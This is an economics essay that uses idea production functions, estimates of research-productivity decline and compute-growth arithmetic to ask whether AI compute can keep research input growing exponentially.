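# Can growth in AI computing power sustain exponential growth of research input?

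## What is research input, and why must it keep growing?

Research input is the total effective effort that a society puts into finding new ideas, measured in researchers. New ideas, such as better machines, seeds, drugs and software, let living standards keep rising over the long run, and keeping the pace of improvement steady has so far taken more researchers every decade. For most of history, people supplied all of this effort. AI systems that do research add a second source, which grows with the number of computer chips available to run them, and the number of chips can grow much faster than the number of trained scientists. How long this could keep research input growing exponentially depends on how fast the input must rise, how quickly chips accumulate and wear out, how much money goes into them, and how much better chips and software become.

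Unlike most goods, ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but a programmer has to write the spreadsheet only once. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for new ones.

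A simple identity links growth to the search:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × research input

Technology here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets per unit of labour and capital combined. Research productivity is the TFP growth rate per researcher. If 1,000 researchers raise TFP by 2% this year, and the same 2% takes 2,000 researchers a generation later, research productivity has halved. By definition, TFP growth equals the number of researchers times research productivity, but economists have argued for thirty years over whether research productivity stays constant.

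### Constant effort or rising effort

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, and in many later models that follow it, research productivity is constant. A fixed number of researchers therefore produces the same percentage growth every year. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, so a permanent government subsidy for research would permanently raise it.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of the industrial countries contradicts this. Research effort there had grown enormously, and growth rates had not followed. He altered Romer's model so that progress can get harder as technology advances. In the form that his 2021 review gives it, writing S for research input and A for the level of technology, the idea production function is:

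growth rate of A = S^λ ÷ A^β

Lambda (λ) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and beta (β) sets how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If beta is zero, the level of technology drops out of the equation and the model gives Romer's result again. If beta is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder, so growth fades towards zero with a fixed number of researchers, and steady growth requires the number of researchers to grow exponentially. Since researchers come from the population, the long-run growth rate in Jones's model depends on population growth. In a 2018 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Romer himself said that Jones was right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns, and that his own 1990 model had predicted much too fast an acceleration.

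### The American record since the 1930s

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of research input and output. It measures the output of research across the whole US economy by TFP growth, averaged by decade. Input is harder to measure, because laboratories buy equipment as well as hire people. The paper starts with investment in intellectual property, as recorded in the national accounts. This is mostly research and development but also covers software, books, music and films. The paper then divides this investment by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, which the paper calls the effective number of researchers.

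Matt Clancy's OECD review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Spending quadruples, but the effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years. Dividing spending by the wage corrects for a richer economy spending more on everything. It also gives less weight to less talented recruits, if their pay reflects their talent.

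By this measure, American research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, an average of 4.3% a year, while TFP growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. It rose slightly in the 1990s because TFP growth recovered, but it still fell by a factor of eight from the 1960s to the 2000s. If research productivity falls by 5.1% a year, a country must double its research effort about every thirteen and a half years to keep its growth rate constant.

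TFP is a poor measure of invention. Clancy cites work that attributes much of the American slowdown since 2000 to consumers buying more services and workers moving house less often. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) notes that TFP in Italy has been flat since 1970 while income per person doubled, which would be odd if the country had stopped advancing. Bloom and colleagues also leave out research done abroad. These criticisms are fair, but they would have to explain a very large gap. If research productivity had been constant, innovation in the 2000s would have been 23 times as fast as in the 1930s, with TFP showing none of the acceleration.

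Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen within particular fields and firms, as well as in national totals. In the late 1990s, defenders of the older models had suggested that a larger economy may simply make more kinds of things, so that its researchers spread out over more products and the number working on each stays the same. Research productivity could then be constant within each product line while falling in the national totals. But in raising seed yields, it fell by about 5% a year. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they could follow, by around 10% a year on average, though they concede that the firm data are weaker evidence. In computer chips, research effort rose 18-fold while the pace of improvement held steady.

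Writing for VoxEU, the four economists compare the search for ideas to drilling for oil. There may be plenty left, but each barrel is deeper and costs more to extract. They are less sure why ideas are getting harder to find. One possible reason is that newcomers have more to learn before they reach the frontier. Teams have also grown larger and more specialised. Clancy leaves open a different explanation, that the institutions supporting research have decayed, for instance because companies have retreated from basic science.

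### The dispute over the yardstick

The economic historian Brad DeLong found the framing odd in *Must-Read* (January 2017). Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, to some 32 million times its starting level, and he saw no reason to be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did. (The 25-fold figure for researchers came from an early draft; the later figure is 18.) In his view, exponential models shouldn't be the default just because they are easy to write down. In *Should-Read* (September 2017), he granted that progress was getting harder in the specification the paper used, but asked why that should be the benchmark.

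The choice of unit can reverse the conclusion that research productivity is falling. Guzey and colleagues recalculated the chip case assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, and found that research productivity was about 64,000 times higher in 2014 than in 1971. In a less extreme example from Clancy, American agricultural research stayed roughly level between 1980 and 2008 while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year. That is 1.5% growth on a yield of 100 bushels but 1% on a yield of 150, so research productivity is constant if measured in bushels and falls by a third if measured in percentage growth.

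Bloom and colleagues had conceded part of this in their paper, writing that ideas have no natural unit and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. They replied more fully in September 2021, to Guzey's group rather than to DeLong. They argue that exponential growth is the right yardstick because living standards in countries like the United States have grown exponentially for more than a century. They also ask whether anyone believes that the same number of researchers was working to increase chip density in 1975 and in 2005. They add that where a technology improves only by equal steps while research effort multiplies, exponential growth must be even harder to achieve.

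DeLong's objection undermines the paper's title more than its arithmetic. He does not deny that each new doubling of chip density takes many more researchers than the early ones did. Clancy surveys a much wider range of measures and finds few exceptions to the rule that constant proportional progress needs ever larger research effort. But the objection does establish that this requirement depends on the goal. A society content with an extra bushel and a half each year might manage with constant research input, while one that wants steady percentage growth in income has to keep increasing it.

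### Where human researchers may run short

In a 2021 review, Jones gives a rough account of why American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s. Most of the sources of growth he lists cannot last.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | People can study for only part of their lives |
| Larger share of the population in work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100% |
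| Better matching of people and capital to uses | 0.3 | Gains stop once the matching is as good as it can be |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Lasts only while the population grows |

Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and the split between the last two rows depends on an assumed value for how strongly ideas respond to researchers. Even so, these sources of growth are limited. Schooling rose by nearly a year per decade through the twentieth century and has since levelled off. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over 0.75%. That share could still rise a lot, but it can't keep tripling indefinitely. Once only population growth contributes, Jones's figures imply long-run growth of about 0.3% a year.

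Part of the slowdown has already happened. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Adding China and Russia nearly removes the drop (3.2% before 2003, 3.0% after), although Jones questions how much of China's research advanced the frontier rather than catching up to it. Low birth rates could also slow the growth in researchers. Women in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children in 2015–2020, below the roughly two needed to keep a population stable. If the number of researchers shrinks steadily, technology in these models approaches a ceiling.

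However, fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research full-time. In 2016, women still made up less than 12% of American inventors, and billions of people in China, India and elsewhere have had little chance to become scientists. Jones thinks the number of researchers worldwide could grow three-fold or even seven-fold. But this increase can happen only once, and at the historical American rate of 4.3% a year, even a seven-fold increase would be complete in about 45 years.

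### Chips as a source of research input

In his review, Jones also raises the possibility that AI could "augment or even replace people as researchers". He starts from a model in which an economy's output comes from many separate tasks, and automating a task lets a unit of capital do it instead of a worker. When this model is applied to research, some of that capital is computing equipment.

An AI model that writes text or computer code is stored as a very long list of numbers. To answer a request, a computer combines it with those numbers through an enormous number of multiplications and additions. "Compute" means both this arithmetic and the capacity to perform it. An ordinary processor does a few operations at a time. AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, suit this work better because they do thousands at once.

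Training sets the numbers' values. Developers start with random values, run huge amounts of text and other data through the model, and have the computer slightly adjust the numbers each time the model's prediction is wrong. For a leading model, this can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but every use takes compute, so a model that has many users or works on long problems needs many chips.

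The trained model is nonrival, like Jones's spreadsheet, because the developer can copy the list of numbers at almost no cost. Chip time is rival, because a chip working on one problem can't work on another at the same time. So once a model can do research, how much it does at any moment depends on how many chips its owner can give it. Suppose, for illustration, that one chip running the model does as much research in a year as one human researcher. Each additional 100,000 chips would then add the equivalent of 100,000 researchers to research input. Training 100,000 more people for the same work would take about two decades of schooling and draw them away from other jobs.

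In practice, chips translate into researchers less directly than that. Developers need the same chips to train the next model and to run experiments, so only part of the stock can go to inference. Copies of a single model may also think alike, and so duplicate one another's work more than a hundred thousand separately educated people would. Research also consists of many tasks. If each is indispensable and the model can do only some of them, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, however many chips are running.

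AI also makes research input harder to count. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by a skilled researcher's salary, so a laboratory that spends $200 million on chips when that salary is $200,000 adds 1,000 effective researchers, whatever the chips accomplish. Another method, counting in human-researcher equivalents, estimates how many people would have produced the same research. If next year's chips do twice the work at the same price, the second count doubles, while the first stays at 1,000 and the gain appears as higher research productivity. A growth rate for AI researchers in human equivalents is therefore not quite comparable to the 4.3% a year in the American record.

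## How fast must research input grow for a given pace of discovery?

Putting a number on the required growth takes a slightly fuller form of the idea production function, with a constant, alpha (α), that converts researchers into percentage points of growth:

g_A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology, A is its level and S is research input. Multiplying by A^(−β) is the same as dividing by A^β, so apart from α this is the equation from Jones's review. The growth of research input that keeps g_A constant follows in three steps.

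1. Take logarithms of both sides, which turns the products into sums: ln g_A = ln α + λ ln S − β ln A.
2. Work out how each term changes over time. The rate of change of a logarithm is a growth rate, and α never changes, so: growth rate of g_A = λ × g_S − β × g_A, where g_S is the growth rate of research input.
3. A constant pace of discovery means that the left side is zero. Therefore g_S = β × g_A ÷ λ.

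For example, if β is 3 and λ is 1, research input must grow by 6% a year for technology to improve by 2% a year.

The equation in step 2 also covers a society off this path. Discovery speeds up when λ × g_S is larger than β × g_A and slows down when it is smaller. In the long run the pace settles at λ × g_S ÷ β. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could speed up research, puts the current growth of global research effort at less than 5% a year. With the same β and λ, that could sustain technological growth of at most about 1.7% a year.

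The growth rates in these formulas are continuous, meaning that each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 3% a year, the continuous rate is almost the same as the ordinary percentage increase, but for something that multiplies by 2.5 every year, the continuous rate is 92% while the ordinary increase is 150%.

### Beta, or fishing out

Economists often call the effect that β measures "fishing out", after a pond where the first anglers take the easy fish. An example in Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* corresponds to a β of exactly 1. A cook invents one new recipe a year. When the world has ten recipes, that is 10% growth, and when it has a hundred, it is 1%. Each time the number of recipes doubles, the number of cooks must also double to keep the growth rate constant.

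Each doubling of A multiplies the research input needed for the same percentage growth by 2^β, which is 1.15 if β is 0.2 and 8.6 if β is 3.1. Jones points out that when β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help researchers take larger absolute steps, but not large enough to maintain percentage growth. When β is above 1, even steps of a fixed absolute size get harder.

US data give an estimate of β for the whole economy. Research input grew by 4.3% a year on average. TFP growth averaged roughly 1.65% a year, and that rate itself shrank by about 0.8% a year. Putting these figures into the equation from step 2, with λ = 1, gives −0.8 = 4.3 − β × 1.65, so β is about 3.1. Bloom and colleagues made the same calculation for particular technologies, also with λ = 1.

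| What improves | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| TFP, US agriculture | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 2.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4.4% to 7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.3% to 6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
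| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.3% rise to 3.4% fall | −0.9 to 2.5 |

For the four crops, the high figure counts only research on breeding and engineering better plants. The low figure also counts pesticide and fertiliser research, which grew more slowly. Cotton has the only negative β in the table, because its research productivity rose on this broader count.

Medicine has no β because Bloom and colleagues measure its output in new drugs and years of life saved. Neither is a level of technology, so there is no growth rate of technology to divide by in calculating β. The trend in medicine is similar, though with interruptions. Clancy notes periods, mostly before 1990, when constant research on a disease brought constant or even increasing gains.

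The β for chips in the table is one-fifteenth of the economy's, mostly because technology is measured differently in the two cases. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, roughly twenty times as fast as TFP. Multiplying each β by its own growth rate gives the growth in research input that each kind of progress required, which was about 7% a year for chips and about 5% for the economy. If engineers had tracked some feature of chips that improved by only 1.65% a year, the same growth in research input would have produced a β of about 4. A β is therefore usable only with the measure of technology it was estimated from. The economy-wide β is the relevant one for AI systems that work on the whole range of problems people work on.

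### How firm is the figure of 3.1?

There is also evidence of falling research productivity outside the United States. Clancy describes a replication of the firm-level results in which research productivity fell about as fast in Germany as in the United States, and much faster in China. Results for Japanese industries are mixed, and the overall decline is not statistically significant. In German information services, however, TFP growth per researcher was higher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before. Machine learning follows the general pattern. In computer vision, the number of people publishing rose about tenfold, but progress on standard tests did not speed up.

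Research also has aims that the chosen measure misses. Much crop research makes plants cheaper to protect or more resistant to drought, which does little for yields in a normal year. Clancy accepts this, but calculates that because corn research grew 6-fold to 20-fold, the share devoted to yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95% for research productivity to have stayed constant. He finds some decline plausible, but not one that large. The true β for crops is probably lower than the table's but still well above zero.

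Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers in that year. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that yields benefits over many years and gradually loses its value. The objection is right about agriculture, where a new variety takes years to reach the fields, but it affects the trend less than one might expect. If today's growth came from the researchers of twenty years ago, and research input grew by 4.3% a year throughout, the number of researchers used would be 2.4 times too high in every year. Research productivity would be higher at each date but would fall just as fast. Loss of value is a more serious complication, since some research only replaces knowledge that has stopped being useful. But a society that wants steady growth has to do that research too.

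*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) more directly challenges the view that ideas are getting harder to find. It uses US Census Bureau records on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that a given percentage increase in research spending raised productivity by much more at the end of the period than at the start. The return on each extra dollar also rose. If this held for the economy as a whole, β would be lower than 3.1 and the required growth of research input would fall in proportion.

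It isn't clear that it holds, though. A firm's gain from its research is a different quantity from what society learns per researcher. Economists usually calculate a firm's productivity from its sales, so a firm that can charge higher prices looks more productive. Ando and colleagues also start from the fact that research investment has grown robustly while national productivity growth has stagnated, and that combination gives the estimate of 3.1. Their evidence suggests that some of the stagnation has causes other than a shortage of ideas. I would treat 3.1 as a reasonable central value, with the plausible range extending further below it than above.

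### Lambda, or stepping on toes

When two laboratories race towards the same discovery, the slower one adds little. Some experiments also can't be designed until the results of earlier ones are in. λ accounts for both effects. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.75, the pace rises by a factor of 1.68, and if λ is 0.5, by a factor of 1.41.

Economists usually estimate λ by regression. They collect figures for many countries or years and regress the logarithm of new ideas produced on the logarithms of research input and the existing stock of ideas. The coefficient on research input is λ, and the coefficient on the stock is 1 − β. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of these methods, notes that the results depend heavily on the choice of data. Some studies measure input in dollars and others in full-time researchers, and many measure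 output in patents. Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled the available estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input.

Individual estimates vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of λ published between 1988 and 2006, ranging from 0.10 to 0.85. Several come from studies of how patents respond to research in the United States, and these lie between 0.12 and 0.34. The same list gives estimates of 1 − β from 0.02 to 1.44, so β ranges from about −0.4 to 1. These values are much lower than 3.1, but a stock of patents can grow much faster than TFP, and as with chips, the faster-growing measure has a smaller β.

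Research input and the stock of ideas have both risen smoothly for decades, so it is hard to tell from a regression whether disappointing growth came from researchers getting in one another's way or from ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that λ is 1, but their estimate of β depends on that assumption. With λ at 0.75 and the same American data, the equation from step 2 becomes −0.8 = 0.75 × 4.3 − β × 1.65, which gives a β of about 2.4. This is lower than their estimate because a lower λ means the extra researchers achieved less, so ideas getting harder to find accounts for less of the slowdown.

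The ratio β ÷ λ, which sets the required growth of research input, is almost the same in both cases, at 3.1 and 3.2. Past steady growth is therefore a fairly good guide to the research input that future steady growth would require, even though nobody knows λ. The uncertainty about λ matters far more for sudden increases in research.

### A jump in effort and growth in effort

At any moment the level of technology is fixed, so the pace of discovery depends only on S^λ. Doubling the pace immediately requires multiplying research input by 2^(1/λ). This factor is 2 if λ is 1 and about 2.5 if λ is 0.75. If λ is 0.2, well within the range of the patent studies, the factor is 32.

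A one-time jump in research input raises growth only temporarily. Suppose technology grows by 1% a year, with β at 3.1, λ at 1 and research input growing at the required 3.1%. If a government then doubles the number of researchers overnight, technology growth jumps to 2%. If the number of researchers stays flat afterwards, growth is back at 1% after about 16 years and continues to fall. If the number instead resumes growing by 3.1% a year, technology growth drifts down towards 1%, passing 1.33% after about 22 years. In this case, the level of technology ends up about 25% higher than it would otherwise have been, because on a steady path A is proportional to S^(λ/β) and 2^(1/3.1) is 1.25.

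To sustain the doubled pace of 2% a year, research input must also grow twice as fast after the jump as before, because technology now gets harder to improve twice as quickly. Without the jump, faster input growth would also double the pace, but slowly. If input growth rises from 3.1% to 6.2% a year, the pace of discovery is still only about 1.6% a year after 22 years.

Jones similarly distinguishes a one-time rise in researcher quality from continuing growth in it. If each year of schooling makes a person 5% more productive and researchers always get twenty years of it, they are more productive than unschooled workers by a fixed multiple. That gain could be equivalent to doubling their number, but it happens only once. For quality to replace growth in the number of researchers, each generation would have to learn proportionally more per hour of study than the one before, and Jones sees essentially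 no evidence that people do. A better AI model also raises research input by a multiple, but growth continues only if models keep improving.

### Three targets

The calculations below start with technology growing by 1% a year and research input at the level that produces this growth today, with β = 3.1 and λ = 1.

To hold the pace of discovery steady, research input must grow by 3.1 × 1% ÷ 1 = 3.1% a year. At that rate it doubles about every 22 years and rises by 36% in a decade. The American average of 4.3% a year would be more than enough.

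To double the pace of discovery permanently, research input must double at once and then grow by 6.2% a year. After ten years it is 3.7 times its starting level, and it continues to double about every eleven years.

The target of fitting a century of progress into ten years comes from Forethought, which illustrates it by compressing the years since 1925 into a single decade. The first Moon landing then takes place in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

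To make a hundred years of progress in ten, technology must grow ten times as fast, an average of 10% a year. The steady-state formula gives a continuous growth rate of 0.31 for research input, which is far too low here because the formula assumes technology is already growing at 10% a year, while here it starts at 1%. Ten years of input growth at 0.31 would deliver only about 37 years' worth of progress. The right figure comes from adding up the progress made over the ten years, as follows.

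1. Set A to 1 at the start. Growth is then 1% and research input grows from its starting level by a factor of e^(gt) after t years, where g is the unknown continuous rate. The production function becomes: dA/dt = 0.01 × e^(λgt) × A^(1−β).
2. Collect the terms in A on one side: A^(β−1) dA = 0.01 × e^(λgt) dt.
3. Integrate over ten years: (A^β − 1) ÷ β = 0.01 × (e^(10λg) − 1) ÷ (λg).
4. A century of growth at 1% multiplies A by e, or 2.72. With β at 3.1, A^β is 22.2 and the left side is 6.84.
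5. Find by trial the g that makes the right side equal 6.84 when λ is 1. The answer is 0.60.

At a continuous growth rate of 0.60, research input grows by 83% a year and ends the decade about 410 times as large as it began. At 5% a year, it would end the decade about 1.6 times as large. A 410-fold increase in today's full-time researchers would mean around 4 billion people, roughly half of everyone alive.

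After five years, research input is 20 times its starting level, but technology has advanced by only about 22 years' worth. The other 78 years' worth comes in the second half of the decade, and by the end technology is growing by almost 19% a year. If input instead jumped ten-fold immediately and then grew at a rate of 0.31 a year, technology would advance by the same total with a smaller final input, 222 times the starting level, because discovery would run at full speed from the first day.

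The table shows the effect of setting λ to 0.75. One column keeps β at 3.1, and the other uses 2.4, the value that fits the American record with this λ.

| Target | λ = 1, β = 3.1 | λ = 0.75, β = 3.1 | λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 1% a year | 3.1% a year | 4.1% a year | 3.2% a year |
| Double to 2% a year | Jump 2-fold, then 6.2% a year | Jump 2.5-fold, then 8.3% a year | Jump 2.5-fold, then 6.4% a year |
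| A century in ten years | Continuous rate 0.60, 410-fold in all | Continuous rate 0.80, 3,100-fold in all | Continuous rate 0.72, 1,400-fold in all |

Of the two columns with λ at 0.75, the last is more consistent, because changing λ without changing β implies a history that did not happen. It barely changes the input needed to hold the pace of discovery, but it more than triples the input needed to fit a century of discovery into a decade. The more sudden the acceleration, the more the required input depends on how well researchers can work in parallel.

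The calculation for the third target leaves out two things that make it harder to reach. One is the delay that Alston and Pardey stress. At a continuous rate of 0.60, research input doubles every fourteen months, so half of the final workforce joins in the last fourteen months of the decade. If these researchers' discoveries take several years to reach farms, factories and hospitals, they arrive too late to count toward the target. The same delay matters little for steady growth over a century.

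Any research tasks that only people can do also limit the pace of discovery. If machines did half of the work on a project instantly, and the people on it moved all their hours to the other half, the project would go only twice as fast.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built this feature into a model of the whole economy, including the production of ideas, and call the tasks that remain slow "weak links". In their simulation, growth eventually rises to at least 5% a year, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. They describe these numbers as very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much work had been automated in the past. They also calibrated the model to the history of automation, so it will underestimate growth if AI takes over research tasks much faster than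 earlier machines took over other work.

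## How much compute growth does that require?

The number of effective AI researchers, N, is the number of human researchers whose output the AI systems doing research would match. It is a product of four things:

N = k × compute stock × research share × algorithmic efficiency

The research share is the fraction of chips that run AI systems as researchers, as opposed to training models or running experiments. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of AI work of a fixed quality that developers get from each unit of computation, and k converts that work into human researchers. As long as k is constant, it drops out and the growth rates of the other three add:

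g_N = growth of compute stock + growth of research share + growth of algorithmic efficiency

Forethought made a version of this calculation in March 2025 and found that the number of AI researchers could grow 25× a year. The compute available for running models was growing by very roughly 2.5× a year, and the cost of running a model of a given quality was falling about 10× a year. As continuous rates, these are 0.92 and 2.30, which sum to 3.22 a year. The 10× figure is too high for the formula above because it is based on the price of AI output. That price fell 500-fold in under three years, partly because of cheaper chips and larger training runs.

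*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates of the gain from better algorithms alone and got a central rate of 0.92 a year. With that figure the sum is 1.84, or about 6.3× a year. A rising research share could add to it temporarily. If the share went from 1% to 10% of all chips in five years, it would add 0.46 a year, but the share could then rise only another tenfold before reaching 100%.

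### Adding AI researchers to human ones

Total research input, S, is human effort, H, plus N. Adding the two assumes that AI labour can replace human labour. If only people can do some research tasks, or if laboratory equipment is scarce, extra AI researchers would add less than the sum implies. The growth rate of S follows in three steps.

1. Over a year, S rises by H × g_H + N × g_N.
2. Dividing by S gives the growth rate: g_S = (N ÷ S) × g_N + (H ÷ S) × g_H.
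3. N ÷ S is the AI share of research input. Calling it w gives g_S = w × g_N + (1 − w) × g_H.

With β at 3.1 and λ at 1, research input must grow by 3.1% a year to keep TFP growing at 1%. Forethought estimates that human research effort now grows by about 4% a year, which would meet this target without any AI, but low birth rates make a much slower rate plausible later in the century. If human effort grows by 1% a year, the number of AI researchers must grow at an annual rate of (0.031 − (1 − w) × 0.01) ÷ w.

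Subtracting algorithmic gains leaves the growth needed in compute used for research. The table subtracts Tadepalli's central rate of 0.92 and, separately, 0.09, the lowest of the four pooled estimates. All rates are continuous.

| AI share of research input (w) | Growth needed in AI researchers (g_N) | Compute growth needed, algorithms improving at 0.92 | Compute growth needed, algorithms improving at 0.09 |
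|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.11 (8.2× a year) | 1.19 | 2.02 |
| 10% | 0.22 (1.25× a year) | −0.70 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.05 (1.05× a year) | −0.87 | −0.04 |
| 100% | 0.03 (1.03× a year) | −0.89 | −0.06 |

A negative rate means that the compute used for research could shrink and AI would still supply enough growth. With an AI share of 10% and algorithms improving at the central rate, that compute could halve every year. The rates in the table are sensitive to changes in human effort, though. If human effort shrank by 1% a year, AI researchers would have to grow at a rate of 0.40 instead of 0.22 at the same 10% share.

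The high rate of 2.11 applies only at the start, because AI researchers who multiply faster than people quickly become a larger share of the total. If research input grows by exactly 3.1% a year from a 1% AI share, the share reaches 3% after one year and the required g_N drops to 0.7. Over the first ten years N grows 27-fold, an average rate of 0.33. Falling short at first would also slow TFP growth only slightly. If N grew at only 0.5 a year from a 1% share, TFP growth would slip from 1% to about 0.97% over three years and then recover.

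The growth rate needed to fit a century of progress into ten years depends much less on AI's starting share. Solving the previous section's equation with S = H + N, and with N growing at a constant rate, gives a required rate of 1.12 a year from a 1% share, 0.87 from 10%, 0.68 from 50% and 0.60 if AI does all the research. The starting share matters less because, even from 1%, AI researchers would outnumber human ones after about four years, and most of the progress comes after that. If algorithms improve at 0.92 a year, research compute has to grow at only 0.20 a year in the 1% case, or 22%. If they improve at 0.09, it has to grow at 1.03, or 2.8× a year. For this target, uncertainty about algorithms matters more than uncertainty about the starting share.

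### How much human work a chip replaces

Nobody knows k, the conversion rate between AI work and human researchers. If k is a tenth of what a forecaster assumes, there will be a tenth as many AI researchers as forecast at every date, but their number will grow just as fast. Each milestone is then delayed by the time N takes to grow tenfold, which is fifteen months if N grows at 1.84 a year and ten and a half years if it grows at 0.22. A wrong k also leads to a wrong estimate of w, and so of how much AI adds to the growth of total research input today.

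A conversion rate that worsens over time lowers the growth rate of N. Suppose AI takes over the easiest research work first, and each year the next batch of work takes 1.5 times as much compute per human researcher replaced. Then k falls at a rate of 0.41 a year, and g_N is 0.41 lower than the sum of the three growth rates. To offset this for a decade, research compute would have to end up 58 times as large as it would otherwise need to be.

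There is some reason to suspect this happens. According to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software on their own. At that pace, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The researchers' output has almost certainly not kept up, so each extra unit of computation probably replaces less human work than earlier units did. But a burst of adoption inside one company isn't enough to establish the long-run trend, and better models move k in the opposite direction.

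### How large is the AI share today?

No one has measured w directly, and the indirect signs come mostly from fields where AI is unusually useful. Epoch AI found that 4% of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledged using AI in April 2026, rising to 25% by August. Six percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Only slightly more acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

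The counts in Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* come from AI models that read the full text of preprints mentioning AI. They give a share of papers, not a share of the work. If AI did half the work behind the 6% of mathematics papers to which it contributed substantially, and none behind the rest, w in mathematics would be 3%. The share is probably lower in other sciences, since mathematicians need no laboratory. An acknowledgement may also refer only to help with the English.

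Many authors don't disclose that they used AI, which lowers the counts. Times Higher Education, in *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026), reported on a Peking University study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on the matter. Among the papers that the researchers suspected of using such tools, about one in forty disclosed it. Some of the jump in mathematics between April and August may therefore come from authors becoming more willing to mention AI.

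Software that detects AI-written text can't measure w. Epoch AI tested three leading detectors (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). They missed at most 0.7% of passages written by a model from a simple prompt, but about 26% of scientific passages in which a model imitated a particular author. Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the text, and w depends on who did the research.

Epoch AI has also studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used AI models to estimate how long each accepted change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, the changes on 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. If an engineer worked eight hours on one of those days, AI accounted for at least two-thirds of the output. These figures don't measure how much AI contributed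 on other days. A team that builds AI coding tools is also likely to be among their heaviest users.

Other evidence suggests a lower share. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. In an earlier round, models reliably handled well-defined tasks but failed at the more open-ended parts. Tadepalli's calculation assumes that AI has supplied only a small share of the input to AI research in recent years. Anthropic has come closer to measuring the share by sorting its own model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time, and rating how far AI has automated each. But it published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings task by task.

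A fair guess for late 2026 is that AI's share of research input is a few per cent overall and much higher in software. The evidence does not rule out 1% or 10%, and the difference matters a lot for whether AI is already offsetting a slowdown in human research. If algorithms improve at 0.92 a year, sustaining exponential growth of research input requires compute for research to more than triple every year with a 1% share, and requires no compute growth with a 10% share.

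### Do copies of one model duplicate each other?

Copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to share blind spots. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this a severe limitation of current systems, whose copies think much more alike than the members of a human team of the same size. In his example, a hundred copies as clever as Einstein might have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein with one Bohr to argue with.

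Copies also have advantages over people. A new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of education, and copies can share code and experiment records. Trammell expects the number of researchers who can usefully work together to make a large one-time jump when machines replace people. Developers may eventually be able to train copies to differ from one another more than people do.

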